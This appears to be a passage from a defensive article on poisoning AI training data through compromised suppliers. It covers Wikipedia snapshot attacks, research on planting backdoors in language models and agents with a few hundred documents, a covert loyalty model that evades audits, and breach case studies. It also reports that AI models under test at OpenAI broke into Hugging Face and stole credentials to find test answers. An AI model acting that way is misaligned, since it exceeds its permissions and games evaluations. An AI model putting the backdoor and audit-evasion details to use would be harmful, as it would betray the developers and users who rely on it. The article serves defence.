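Carlini and colleagues calculated this figure rather than carrying out an attack, because they judged it unethical to make malicious edits. The calculation is cautious in assuming the worst case for copying times and only one attempt per article. But it assumes that Wikimedia doesn't limit or block an account that edits a huge number of pages, which they admit is unrealistic. The figure makes more sense as a success rate, meaning that someone who tried to poison 1,000 articles would get about 65 into the snapshot.

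Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Of the 35 other languages in the study, 22 had a higher estimated rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

Hashes don't help here, because the altered file is the one the supplier published. *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file* (2025), a ticket on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, describes adding a list of SHA-256 hashes to each export from a new snapshot system. A developer who checks those hashes confirms that the file arrived intact, including any sentence the attacker added.

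The new system's exports draw on a table of current page versions that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, so the attack's article-by-article prediction may no longer apply. There seems to be no published estimate for the new files. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records that Wikimedia stopped its mid-month snapshots in January 2026. In the same ticket, an engineer wrote that there was no plan to remove the job that produces the older system's file of current articles.

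### Random order and delayed release

The two remedies in the NSA guidance, random order and a delay for review, also come from Carlini and colleagues. On English Wikipedia, volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours in random order, an edit that survived for 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance of entering the snapshot.

The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, so this higher figure doesn't mean that random order would make things worse. The researchers' rougher calculation, which assumes that an attacker can edit about an hour before the copying, is a fairer comparison. Of reverted edits, 32% last that long, so random order would cut the success rate from about a third to a tenth.

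The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore an edit after a volunteer removes it. Attackers can get hold of many accounts. Bri, Kolbe and colleagues (2025) report in *35,000 user accounts compromised, locked in attempted credential-stuffing attack* that someone broke into more than 35,000 Wikimedia accounts in March 2025 by trying passwords leaked from elsewhere. Wikimedia locked the accounts.

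The second remedy is to hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The corrections are limited to trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. A malicious interface administrator might still get around this with code that makes a moderator's browser approve edits.

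Some reverts take far longer than a day. xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, analysed about 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia projects:

| Time until the revert | Share of reverted edits |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | 55% |
| 48 hours to 30 days | 15% |
| 30 days to one year | 16% |
| More than one year | 13% |

These figures include dictionaries and other projects, as well as reverts that had nothing to do with vandalism, so they don't contradict the 90% estimate for English Wikipedia. But both sets of figures leave out false edits that nobody reverted, which means they overstate how well a delay would work against an attacker who makes small, plausible changes to articles that get little attention.

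Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the attack and later sent it their proposed remedies. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), the ticket for the new export jobs, schedules them for the 1st of the month and doesn't mention random order or a review period. Wikimedia's paid data service now scores each page version for how likely it is to be vandalism, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*. A developer could leave out high-scoring versions, though a subtle false edit might well get a low score.

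### Fifty suppliers

The calculation for 40 approved suppliers gave a 33% chance of at least one compromise in a year. For 50 independent suppliers with the same 1% annual risk each, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, in one year and about 92% over five. The 1% is only an illustration, but a developer with this many suppliers should plan for one of them to eventually deliver poisoned data.

Suppliers are rarely independent, however. Many use the same labelling software, cloud host or download tool, and an attacker who compromises that product can reach all of its users. The table shows how this changes the risk when each supplier's yearly chance of compromise stays at about 1%:

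| Source of each supplier's 1% risk | At least one compromised | All 50 compromised | Average number compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own systems | 39% | Practically 0% | 0.5 |
| Half its own systems, half a shared tool | 23% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| A shared tool | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |

When suppliers share software, it is less likely that any of them will be compromised in a given year, but much more likely that all of them will be compromised at once. In that case, the developer can't find the poisoned data by comparing suppliers, because they all have the same fault. Similarly, if the three annotators use the same labelling program, an intruder who controls it can change all three votes.

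A malicious version of the popular download tool img2dataset, for example, could have affected a large share of the people downloading image datasets. Suppliers can also share upstream data. If 20 of the 50 suppliers include text from the same Wikipedia snapshot, one well-timed edit can reach the developer 20 times, each time with a valid signature.

### Going back to older data

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) are less worried. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, they argue that most companies don't need models built to resist attacks, because ordinary security measures deal with most of the risk more cheaply. Against poisoning, they suggest signing each item together with its label. An attacker can't alter stored pairs without breaking the signatures, and so has to tamper with items before labelling, infiltrate the labelling process, or both.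 In every case, they write, the attacker "can only impact new data", and the developer can return to a known good version.

If a developer learns of a break-in at a supplier, signed older versions of the data let them compare the new release with an old one and see exactly which records the supplier has added or changed. Without those versions, the developer may have no way to tell which records are still trustworthy. It is unclear, however, whether the developer can know that a particular older version is good.

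Suppose the hospital group delivers new X-rays every January, April, July and October. An intruder gets into its database in February 2025 and starts changing diagnoses in each new batch, and the group discovers this in November 2026. If investigators date the break-in correctly, the developer can remove the altered diagnoses by going back to the dataset as it stood after the January 2025 delivery, but it loses the seven later deliveries.

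Suppose the hospital keeps access logs for only a year, so investigators wrongly conclude that the intruder arrived in December 2025. The developer then retains all data delivered up to October 2025, including three poisoned deliveries. The signatures and timestamps on those deliveries are genuine, but they show when the hospital signed the data, not when someone first altered it. If the intruder was there before the developer's first purchase, the developer has no clean version to restore.

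*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes a defence that makes the effect of an old compromise easy to calculate. It defines an attack's "earliness" as the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection. In the simplest version of the defence, the developer trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest k models. An attack with an earliness of τ months can affect only the newest τ models. The attack cannot change the result if the winning answer leads every other answer by more than τ votes among the older models.

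If there are 24 monthly models and an attack began six months ago, 18 models are unaffected. If 14 of those choose one diagnosis and four choose another, the six corrupted models can't overturn the ten-vote lead. If the attack began more than 12 months ago, the corrupted models may outnumber the clean ones, and the guarantee fails even if every clean model agrees.

The method relies on attackers being unable to choose the dates on their examples. This is reasonable for Wang and Feizi's test data, news headlines with publication dates, but not for data from a compromised supplier that provides its own dates. The developer should therefore use the date each record first arrived.

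Hostile material can remain at a trusted source for years. In March 2026, a self-spreading script vandalised pages on several Wikimedia projects. AusCERT's *Week in review* (2026) traces it to a file uploaded to Russian Wikipedia in March 2024. This was malicious code rather than poisoned training data, but if a supplier had poisoned its data for that long, all 24 monthly models would be suspect.

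Raff and colleagues' argument is weakest when nobody discovers the compromise, because the developer then has no reason to go back to a clean version. Monitoring may not help much against an attacker who works slowly. According to the NSA guidance, abrupt changes in a model's performance probably indicate an attack, while slow ones are more likely to be drift, the ordinary change in data over time. If an intruder altered a few diagnoses in each delivery, the effect could easily pass for drift, and the last clean version would become older and less useful with each new delivery.

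## How little a compromised supplier has to change

An intruder who alters a few diagnoses in each delivery is hard to notice. Such small changes may still do harm, even when the developer mixes the hospital's X-rays with far more data from other suppliers. Experiments published since 2025 show that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model with billions of parameters, and that a few dozen false labels may ruin part of a small classifier.

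### About 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because they train on more text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset would have to supply 260 million tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, following a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned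 documents, scattered at random.

The poisoned documents contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

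The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. The clean text also probably does little to teach the model to ignore the trigger, because the trigger never appears in it.

The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on mixtures in which between 0.1% and 5% of the examples were poisoned. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whatever the percentage.

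A supplier of fine-tuning data may need even fewer. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack required. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the attack work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. Raising it cut the number required in the smallest dataset from 90 to 20.

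Diluting a supplier's data is a poor defence against a simple backdoor. A supplier that provides 1% of a developer's documents can plant one about as easily as a supplier that provides half, as long as it can get a few hundred poisoned documents accepted.

### Harder behaviours and later training

The 250-document figure is not a general threshold, because Souly and colleagues tested no amount between 100 and 250, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than the leading models, and that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

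Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They worked with agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then gave the models clean training in following instructions, matching human preferences and completing command-line tasks.

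The backdoor survived all of this. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, it did so on 10.5% of prompts.

The number of poisoned documents mattered much more here than in the gibberish experiment. Poisoning 0.1% of the dataset took roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the unusual string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure is imprecise because it comes from a single training run. Still, the backdoor rarely worked, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. An attacker might accept that rate if the agent has many users.

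In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used a training file of about 60,000 conversations to teach a model to favour a particular politician covertly. Teaching a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 examples. Clean data does dilute some attacks. In the attack that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer*, success depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples.

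Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, but they ran a small simulation in which they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted. Developers can train against harmful answers in general, but they are less likely to train against a behaviour they haven't thought of.

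Later training may weaken a backdoor, but a developer can't count on it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter agent from 100% to 40%, and the rate was 44% after a further stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

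### Forty-eight trucks

A supplier of labels can do damage without any trigger. Dahme, whose signing scheme for vehicle recordings appeared earlier, also attacked the classifier that the scheme protects. Of the roughly 9,600 recordings, about 8,100 are cars and 260 are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars and did not change the sound files. The trained model then classified 95.7% of the trucks in its test set as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as a model trained on the correct labels.

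Overall accuracy is an average over the classes, weighted by their size:

overall accuracy = sum over all classes of (class's share of the test set × accuracy on that class).

Suppose an attack affects only one class, with share β. Accuracy on that class can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so

fall in overall accuracy ≤ β.

Trucks make up about 2.7% of the recordings, so even if the model gets every truck wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most about 2.7 points. Cars make up 84%, so the same attack on them would lower accuracy enough to be noticed. Rare classes are therefore the most exposed, and in medicine these may include the most dangerous diseases.

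The bound holds only if the attack leaves the other classes alone, although Dahme writes that it holds for any model and any attack method. A clumsy attack might also make the model confuse trams with buses. Dahme's claim that such attacks are "provably invisible" to anyone monitoring overall accuracy is also too strong, because detection depends on the size of the test set. On a test set of 1,000 recordings, the margin of error is about two points, so a fall of 2.6 points could be mistaken for chance. On 100,000 recordings, the margin is about 0.2 points, and the same fall would be obvious.

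Dahme tested only one compact model, training it three times at each poisoning rate. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the 48 false labels affected 26% of them. The 0.5% figure therefore makes the attack sound subtler than it was, and an attacker might have to change far more labels in a class with 10,000 examples.

If the clean model had recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered overall accuracy by about two points, but the reported accuracy didn't change. The paper doesn't give the clean model's accuracy on trucks, which would help to show how much of the failure came from the false labels. Its highest poisoning rate, 2%, also requires 192 relabelled trucks, slightly more than the training set contained. The bound is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on these numbers, but the 95.7% figure needs to be replicated on a larger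 dataset.

Dahme also added a visible patch to the relabelled spectrograms as a backdoor trigger. The model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the patch, so the trigger had no effect. The training data contained so few trucks that the false labels alone caused these errors.

### False medical claims

Ordinary test scores may not reveal false facts in training data, just as they may not reveal false labels. The US health agency AHRQ's summary *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a *Nature Medicine* paper by Alber, Yang and colleagues, who planted medical misinformation in a popular dataset of training text. NYU Langone, the medical centre that carried out the work, says the dataset was the Pile and an AI model wrote the misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of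 medical harm.

In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain. A supplier of medical text could easily deliver that much in one batch. This attack also has no trigger, so any patient or doctor who asks about the topic may get the false answer.

The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. A likely reason is that a benchmark covers many topics with a few questions each, so errors about one treatment hardly affect the total score.

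The researchers' defence checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, so it would miss about 81 of every 1,000 harmful answers. NYU Langone does not report how often the check raises false alarms, which would determine whether doctors could tolerate it in daily use.

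A buyer could run a similar check on the delivered text before training, but the knowledge graph also comes from a supplier. If the same intruder can edit both the articles and the graph, the false claims will pass the check.

### What a random audit would find

The obvious test of a delivery is to read some of it. If b of the N documents are bad and the buyer checks n of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one is approximately

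P = 1 − (1 − b/N)ⁿ.

With 250 bad documents in a delivery of 100,000, a check of 1,000 gives 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. In a delivery of 10 million, the same check has a 2.5% chance. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer recognises only one bad document in ten:

| Documents in the delivery | Bad documents | Chance of meeting one in 1,000 checks | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|
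| 100,000 | 250 | 92% | 22% |
| 1 million | 250 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 250 | 2.5% | 0.25% |

If an attacker needs about 250 documents however large the dataset is, an audit of a fixed size is less likely to catch one as deliveries grow. The buyer would have to check about 120,000 documents in a delivery of 10 million to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one, which would take 4,000 hours at two minutes each.

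A clean sample also doesn't rule out thousands of bad documents in a large delivery. If a buyer checks 1,000 documents and finds nothing wrong, then by the usual statistical rule the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the delivery is bad. In a delivery of 10 million, 0.3% is 30,000 documents.

How often reviewers recognise a bad document depends on the attack. A wrong dose in a fluent article is much harder to notice than a page that turns into gibberish. Draganov and colleagues gave AI reviewers a full description of their attack, including its target, and the reviewers still flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples.

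Sabotaged X-ray labels are hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the hospital delivers 100,000 X-rays, of which an intruder has relabelled 200. A sample of 1,000 will contain two of these on average. If the hospital's staff also mislabel 1% of X-rays by accident, a radiologist who rereads the sample will find about 12 errors instead of ten. The buyer should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as the number. Honest mistakes usually go both ways, whereas an intruder who wants a model to miss tumours will only change "tumour" to "healthy".

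The buyer's chance of finding the change also depends on which recordings they check. A buyer worried about trucks might check every recording labelled "truck" and find them all correct, because the 48 relabelled recordings are now labelled "car". A random check of 100 recordings labelled "car" would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of them.

### Which acceptance tests help

A buyer can learn more by training a trial model on the delivery and testing it before accepting the data. Each test suits some attacks and not others:

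| Test | One class relabelled | False claims about one topic | Backdoor with an unknown trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy or general benchmark | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Separate results for each class | Good | Doesn't apply | Poor |
| Questions about high-risk topics | Doesn't apply | Good if they cover the topic | Poor |
| Expert review of a random sample | Good for small deliveries | Good for small deliveries | Depends on how odd the text looks |

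General benchmarks are the least useful tests for detecting poisoning. At the largest model size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. These tests are still worth running to catch careless labelling or corrupted files.

Separate results for each class would have exposed Dahme's attack, since nearly every truck in the test set was classified as a car. The buyer needs enough test examples of each class to detect smaller changes. If a model gets 90% of X-rays of a rare disease right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points with 50 X-rays and less than three with 500.

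The test examples must come from a source other than the supplier. If the hospital provides both the training and test sets, an intruder can relabel the same disease in both, and a model that repeats the false diagnosis will score well. For rare diseases, the buyer could pay independent radiologists to label a few hundred X-rays from another hospital. As long as no supplier sees this set, the buyer can reuse it for every later delivery, which spreads the cost.

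For text, the equivalent is a set of questions about the subjects where a false answer would do the most harm. A developer of a medical model might ask for the maximum dose of every common drug and check the answers against a reference book. These questions work only if they are specific. Lamerton and Roger's auditors never uncovered the model's loyalty with set prompts when they didn't know which politician it favoured, and even when they did know, the best technique worked in at most 17% of attempts. It is much easier for a buyer to list the most dangerous drugs than to list every person or company that a model might secretly favour.

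AI reviewers can read the whole delivery instead of a sample, so they will see any bad document in it, but they may still fail to recognise it. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, an AI reviewer rated how worrying each conversation was. When one in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the top rating came from the attacker. These conversations encouraged extreme acts, which made them easier to spot than the bland examples that got past Draganov and colleagues' reviewers.

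Testing a delivery on a small model can also mislead a buyer, who might do this to save money before using the data to train a large one. The test should be adequate for a simple backdoor, because Souly and colleagues found similar effects at every model size. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest.

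None of these tests can practically find a trigger the buyer can't guess. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and the backdoored model will respond normally to all but one of them.

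## Breaches of trusted suppliers, 2020 to 2026

Intruders have broken into suppliers that many customers trusted, including SolarWinds, which sells software for managing networks, and Ultralytics, which publishes a library for image recognition. Mercor, which sells training data made by experts, was breached through LiteLLM, a software library it used. Hugging Face, the hosting hub, was breached in July 2026.

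| Case | What the intruders did | What signatures and hashes showed | Was training data altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Added code to software updates | The signatures were valid | Not a data supplier |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Published four malicious releases | Two had valid attestations and two had none | No report of it |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March to April 2026 | Published two malicious releases, then took Mercor's files | No published check of Mercor's datasets | No report of it |
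| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stole credentials and read some datasets | The company's software matched its expected hashes | The company found no evidence of it |

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on malicious updates

Large companies and government departments used SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their networks. They had good reason to install its updates promptly and to trust any update with a valid SolarWinds signature.

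Intruders got into SolarWinds' build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program. The security company CrowdStrike found that the intruders' tool waited for a build of Orion to start, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the finished update as usual. From March 2020 it distributed updates containing code that could let the intruders into customers' networks. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

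An engineer who read Orion's stored source code would have found nothing wrong, because the altered file existed only during the build. The equivalent at the hospital group would be an export program that changes diagnoses as it writes each release. The doctors' database would stay correct, but the hospital would sign the false labels. To find the change, someone would have to export the data again on a separate computer and compare the result with the signed release.

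FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the malicious code in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. For about nine months before that, any customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

### Ultralytics: attestations that helped the investigators

Ultralytics had better records of how it built its software. It publishes its library on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, and had adopted Trusted Publishing. This gives a project's automated build workflow a short-lived credential for each upload, so the project doesn't need a permanent one. PyPI can also store an attestation for each release, which identifies the source repository and the workflow that published it.

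The attack came in two rounds. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious release appeared on 4 December and stayed available for about 12 hours. The second appeared the next day and was available for one hour. The second round followed on 7 December, with two more releases.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) confirms that the attestations helped to trace these releases but didn't stop them. For the first two, the attestations and Sigstore's public log showed that the project's real workflow had published the files. Investigators could therefore rule out a stolen upload credential and focus on the source code and the build. They found that the attack had targeted a cache of saved files that the workflow reused in each build.

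For the second round, the attacker used an old upload credential that Ultralytics had never revoked. Investigators could tell these releases were illegitimate because they had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository.

| Releases | Route | Attestation | Would a rule requiring an attestation have blocked them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The project's own build workflow | Valid | No |
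| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | An old upload credential | None | Yes |

This difference didn't protect users because their installation tools didn't yet check attestations. PyPI expects attacks like the second round to become less effective once tools check them, but attacks like the first round would still get through.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket, a software security company, reports that William Woodruff, whose employer helped to build PyPI's attestation system, rejected this and pointed to the valid attestations on the compromised packages. I think Woodruff was right about the first round, because the signing system correctly recorded that Ultralytics' own workflow had published the files. In the second round the attacker did bypass signing, but only because PyPI still accepted the old credential.

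PyPI describes malicious code in the package but no changes to any dataset. Such code could still be useful to a poisoner, because developers train image-recognition models with this library, and code running inside a training program could change labels after the developer has checked their hashes.

### LiteLLM: two and a half hours on PyPI

Mercor's breach began with a compromise of LiteLLM, third-party software that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's developers used a security scanner called Trivy. A hacking group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy and, through it, obtained a credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM containing a program that collected passwords and keys from any computer that installed them.

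| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | TeamPCP compromises Trivy |
| 24 March | The malicious versions of LiteLLM appear on PyPI |
| 1 April | A plaintiff files a class action against Mercor |
| 2 April | *Fortune* reports that Mercor has confirmed the breach |
| 4 April | The Next Web reports that Meta has paused its work with Mercor |

The March dates come from Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Malicious versions of another package, telnyx, appeared on 27 March, which some press reports mistakenly give as the date of the LiteLLM attack. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, from upload to quarantine. Several other reports give about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI ran the repository.

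People downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in that period. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. The rest were set to install a specific older version, which was clean.

PyPI accepted the uploads because they came with a valid credential. The downloaded files would also have matched the hashes listed on PyPI, since PyPI computes those hashes from whatever the publisher uploads. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishing, which uses short-lived credentials, so a thief would now have to use a stolen one almost immediately.

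### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, which is an instance of the shared-tool risk described in the example of fifty suppliers.

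Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reported that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, though security researchers believed TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks down the claimed theft, drawing on court filings and the hackers' own statements:

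| Material | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | About 3 terabytes |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

The stolen files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. It is safer to treat the four-terabyte figure as the gang's claim. The Next Web presents it as Mercor's own finding, but two days later TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted that Mercor had not validated it.

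Mercor's customers worried mainly that the breach had exposed their secrets. A company that makes training data for several competing laboratories knows how each one selects examples and instructs its labellers. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its current projects with Mercor but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data.

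The breach had mixed effects on Mercor's business. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* counts at least seven class actions. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. The company still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and was in talks with investors at twice its previous valuation.

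### Theft and alteration at Mercor

These accounts all describe theft. None reports that anyone altered the data Mercor sells, or that anyone checked it against clean copies. Mercor said in April that outside specialists were carrying out a forensic investigation, but specialists looking for stolen files might not examine whether the answers in a dataset had changed.

The malicious LiteLLM versions searched for database passwords and cloud storage keys, among other things. A thief could steal a dataset with a storage key that only allows reading, but would need one that also allows writing to edit a contractor's answers before delivery.

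Customers could answer part of the question themselves. Suppose a laboratory received a batch of medical answers on 1 March, and hashed and signed it on arrival. The thieves could not have used the LiteLLM attack to alter that batch before delivery, because the malicious versions didn't appear until 24 March. If Mercor still has its own copy, comparing the two would show whether anyone had edited Mercor's files since. A batch delivered on 28 March is harder to verify, because there may be no copy from before the attack. The laboratory could send a sample of the answers back to the doctors who wrote them and ask whether the text has been changed.

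Stolen files could also help an attacker poison training data later. Someone who knows a laboratory's labelling instructions can write false examples that follow them closely. Identity documents and interview videos could help an impostor get hired as one of Mercor's experts. The public reports don't describe anyone doing either of these things, but changing the stolen passwords would not prevent them.

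### The Hugging Face intrusion

In an attack on Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to run code in the system that processes datasets on the hub, which let them steal credentials. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing internally, and that they were looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and published a detailed timeline on 27 July.

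Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company also said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and described its own software as "verified clean".

The first claim rests on a search that found nothing. That would be strong evidence if the company had complete records of every change to every dataset and the intruders couldn't edit them, but a small change could have escaped notice if the records had gaps.

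"Verified clean" is a stronger claim because it implies a comparison with a known good copy. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Italian IT company noze's summary of the later report, explains that the published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) matched their expected hashes. If the intruders had changed even one byte of a published package, its hash would not have matched.

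Comparing hashes would not have detected an attack like the one on SolarWinds, where the altered program was the one the company expected to publish. Hugging Face therefore also had to check how it built its software. The intruders had gained write access to part of its source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes to the code or to the workflows that build it. Together, the two checks are good evidence that nobody had tampered with the software.

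By 27 July, Hugging Face was also listing public datasets as unaffected, according to noze. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the company's conclusions as "bounded findings". For example, Hugging Face found no changes to an internal database from the machines it examined, but this does not establish that nobody changed the database. The same article stresses that the intruders may have been able to make an unauthorised release, even though none occurred.

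There is little reason to suspect that these intruders altered public datasets, because the intrusion was aimed at reading answers, and changing other people's labels wouldn't have helped with that. But a company usually has to report on a breach before it knows who was responsible. Hugging Face published its first statement five days before OpenAI identified its models as the source, so it could not yet cite the intruders' aim as evidence against tampering.

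### What outside hashes and signatures would have added

Hugging Face could verify its software because it had made the software and knew the correct hashes. Most datasets on the hub come from other publishers, who can change them at any time, so a change to a dataset doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

The hub keeps a git history, in which each commit's identifier is a hash computed from the files and the earlier commits. Large files are included through their own SHA-256 hashes. An intruder who edited an old file without adding a commit would therefore create a mismatch between the file and its recorded hash. However, anyone checking for that mismatch on the hub would be relying on records held by the company that had just been breached. A hash stored elsewhere would let them check the file without relying on those records.

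Suppose the hospital group put its X-rays on the hub in May, and a developer recorded the commit's identifier and the files' hashes on its own computers in June. On 12 July, an intruder changes 200 diagnoses. The developer's options depend on how the intruder made the change and what evidence exists outside the hub:

| Evidence held outside the hub | Old version edited in place | New version added under the hospital's name | Forged dataset first published on 12 July |
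|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rely on the hub's investigation | Rely on the hub's investigation | Rely on the hub's investigation |
| Hashes from June | Detects the change | Shows that the version is new, but not who made it | No help |
| The hospital's signature, checked with a key from the hospital | Detects the change | Detects the forgery | Detects the forgery |

A developer who wants to keep using the June version needs only the June hashes. To judge a newer version, the developer needs a signature, because the intruder could add a version to the hub but could not sign it with a key that the hospital keeps elsewhere. The signature protects developers only if they check it themselves, instead of relying on the hub's "verified" badge, and reject unsigned versions.

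Outside hashes could also have strengthened Hugging Face's public statement. The company could have asked publishers to compare their own copies with those on the hub. If an intruder had altered 1% of the datasets, 300 randomly chosen publishers would have had about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one mismatch. A sample of this size would be a good test for widespread tampering, but it would probably miss an attack on a single dataset, where only that dataset's hash would help.

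### The record of real cases

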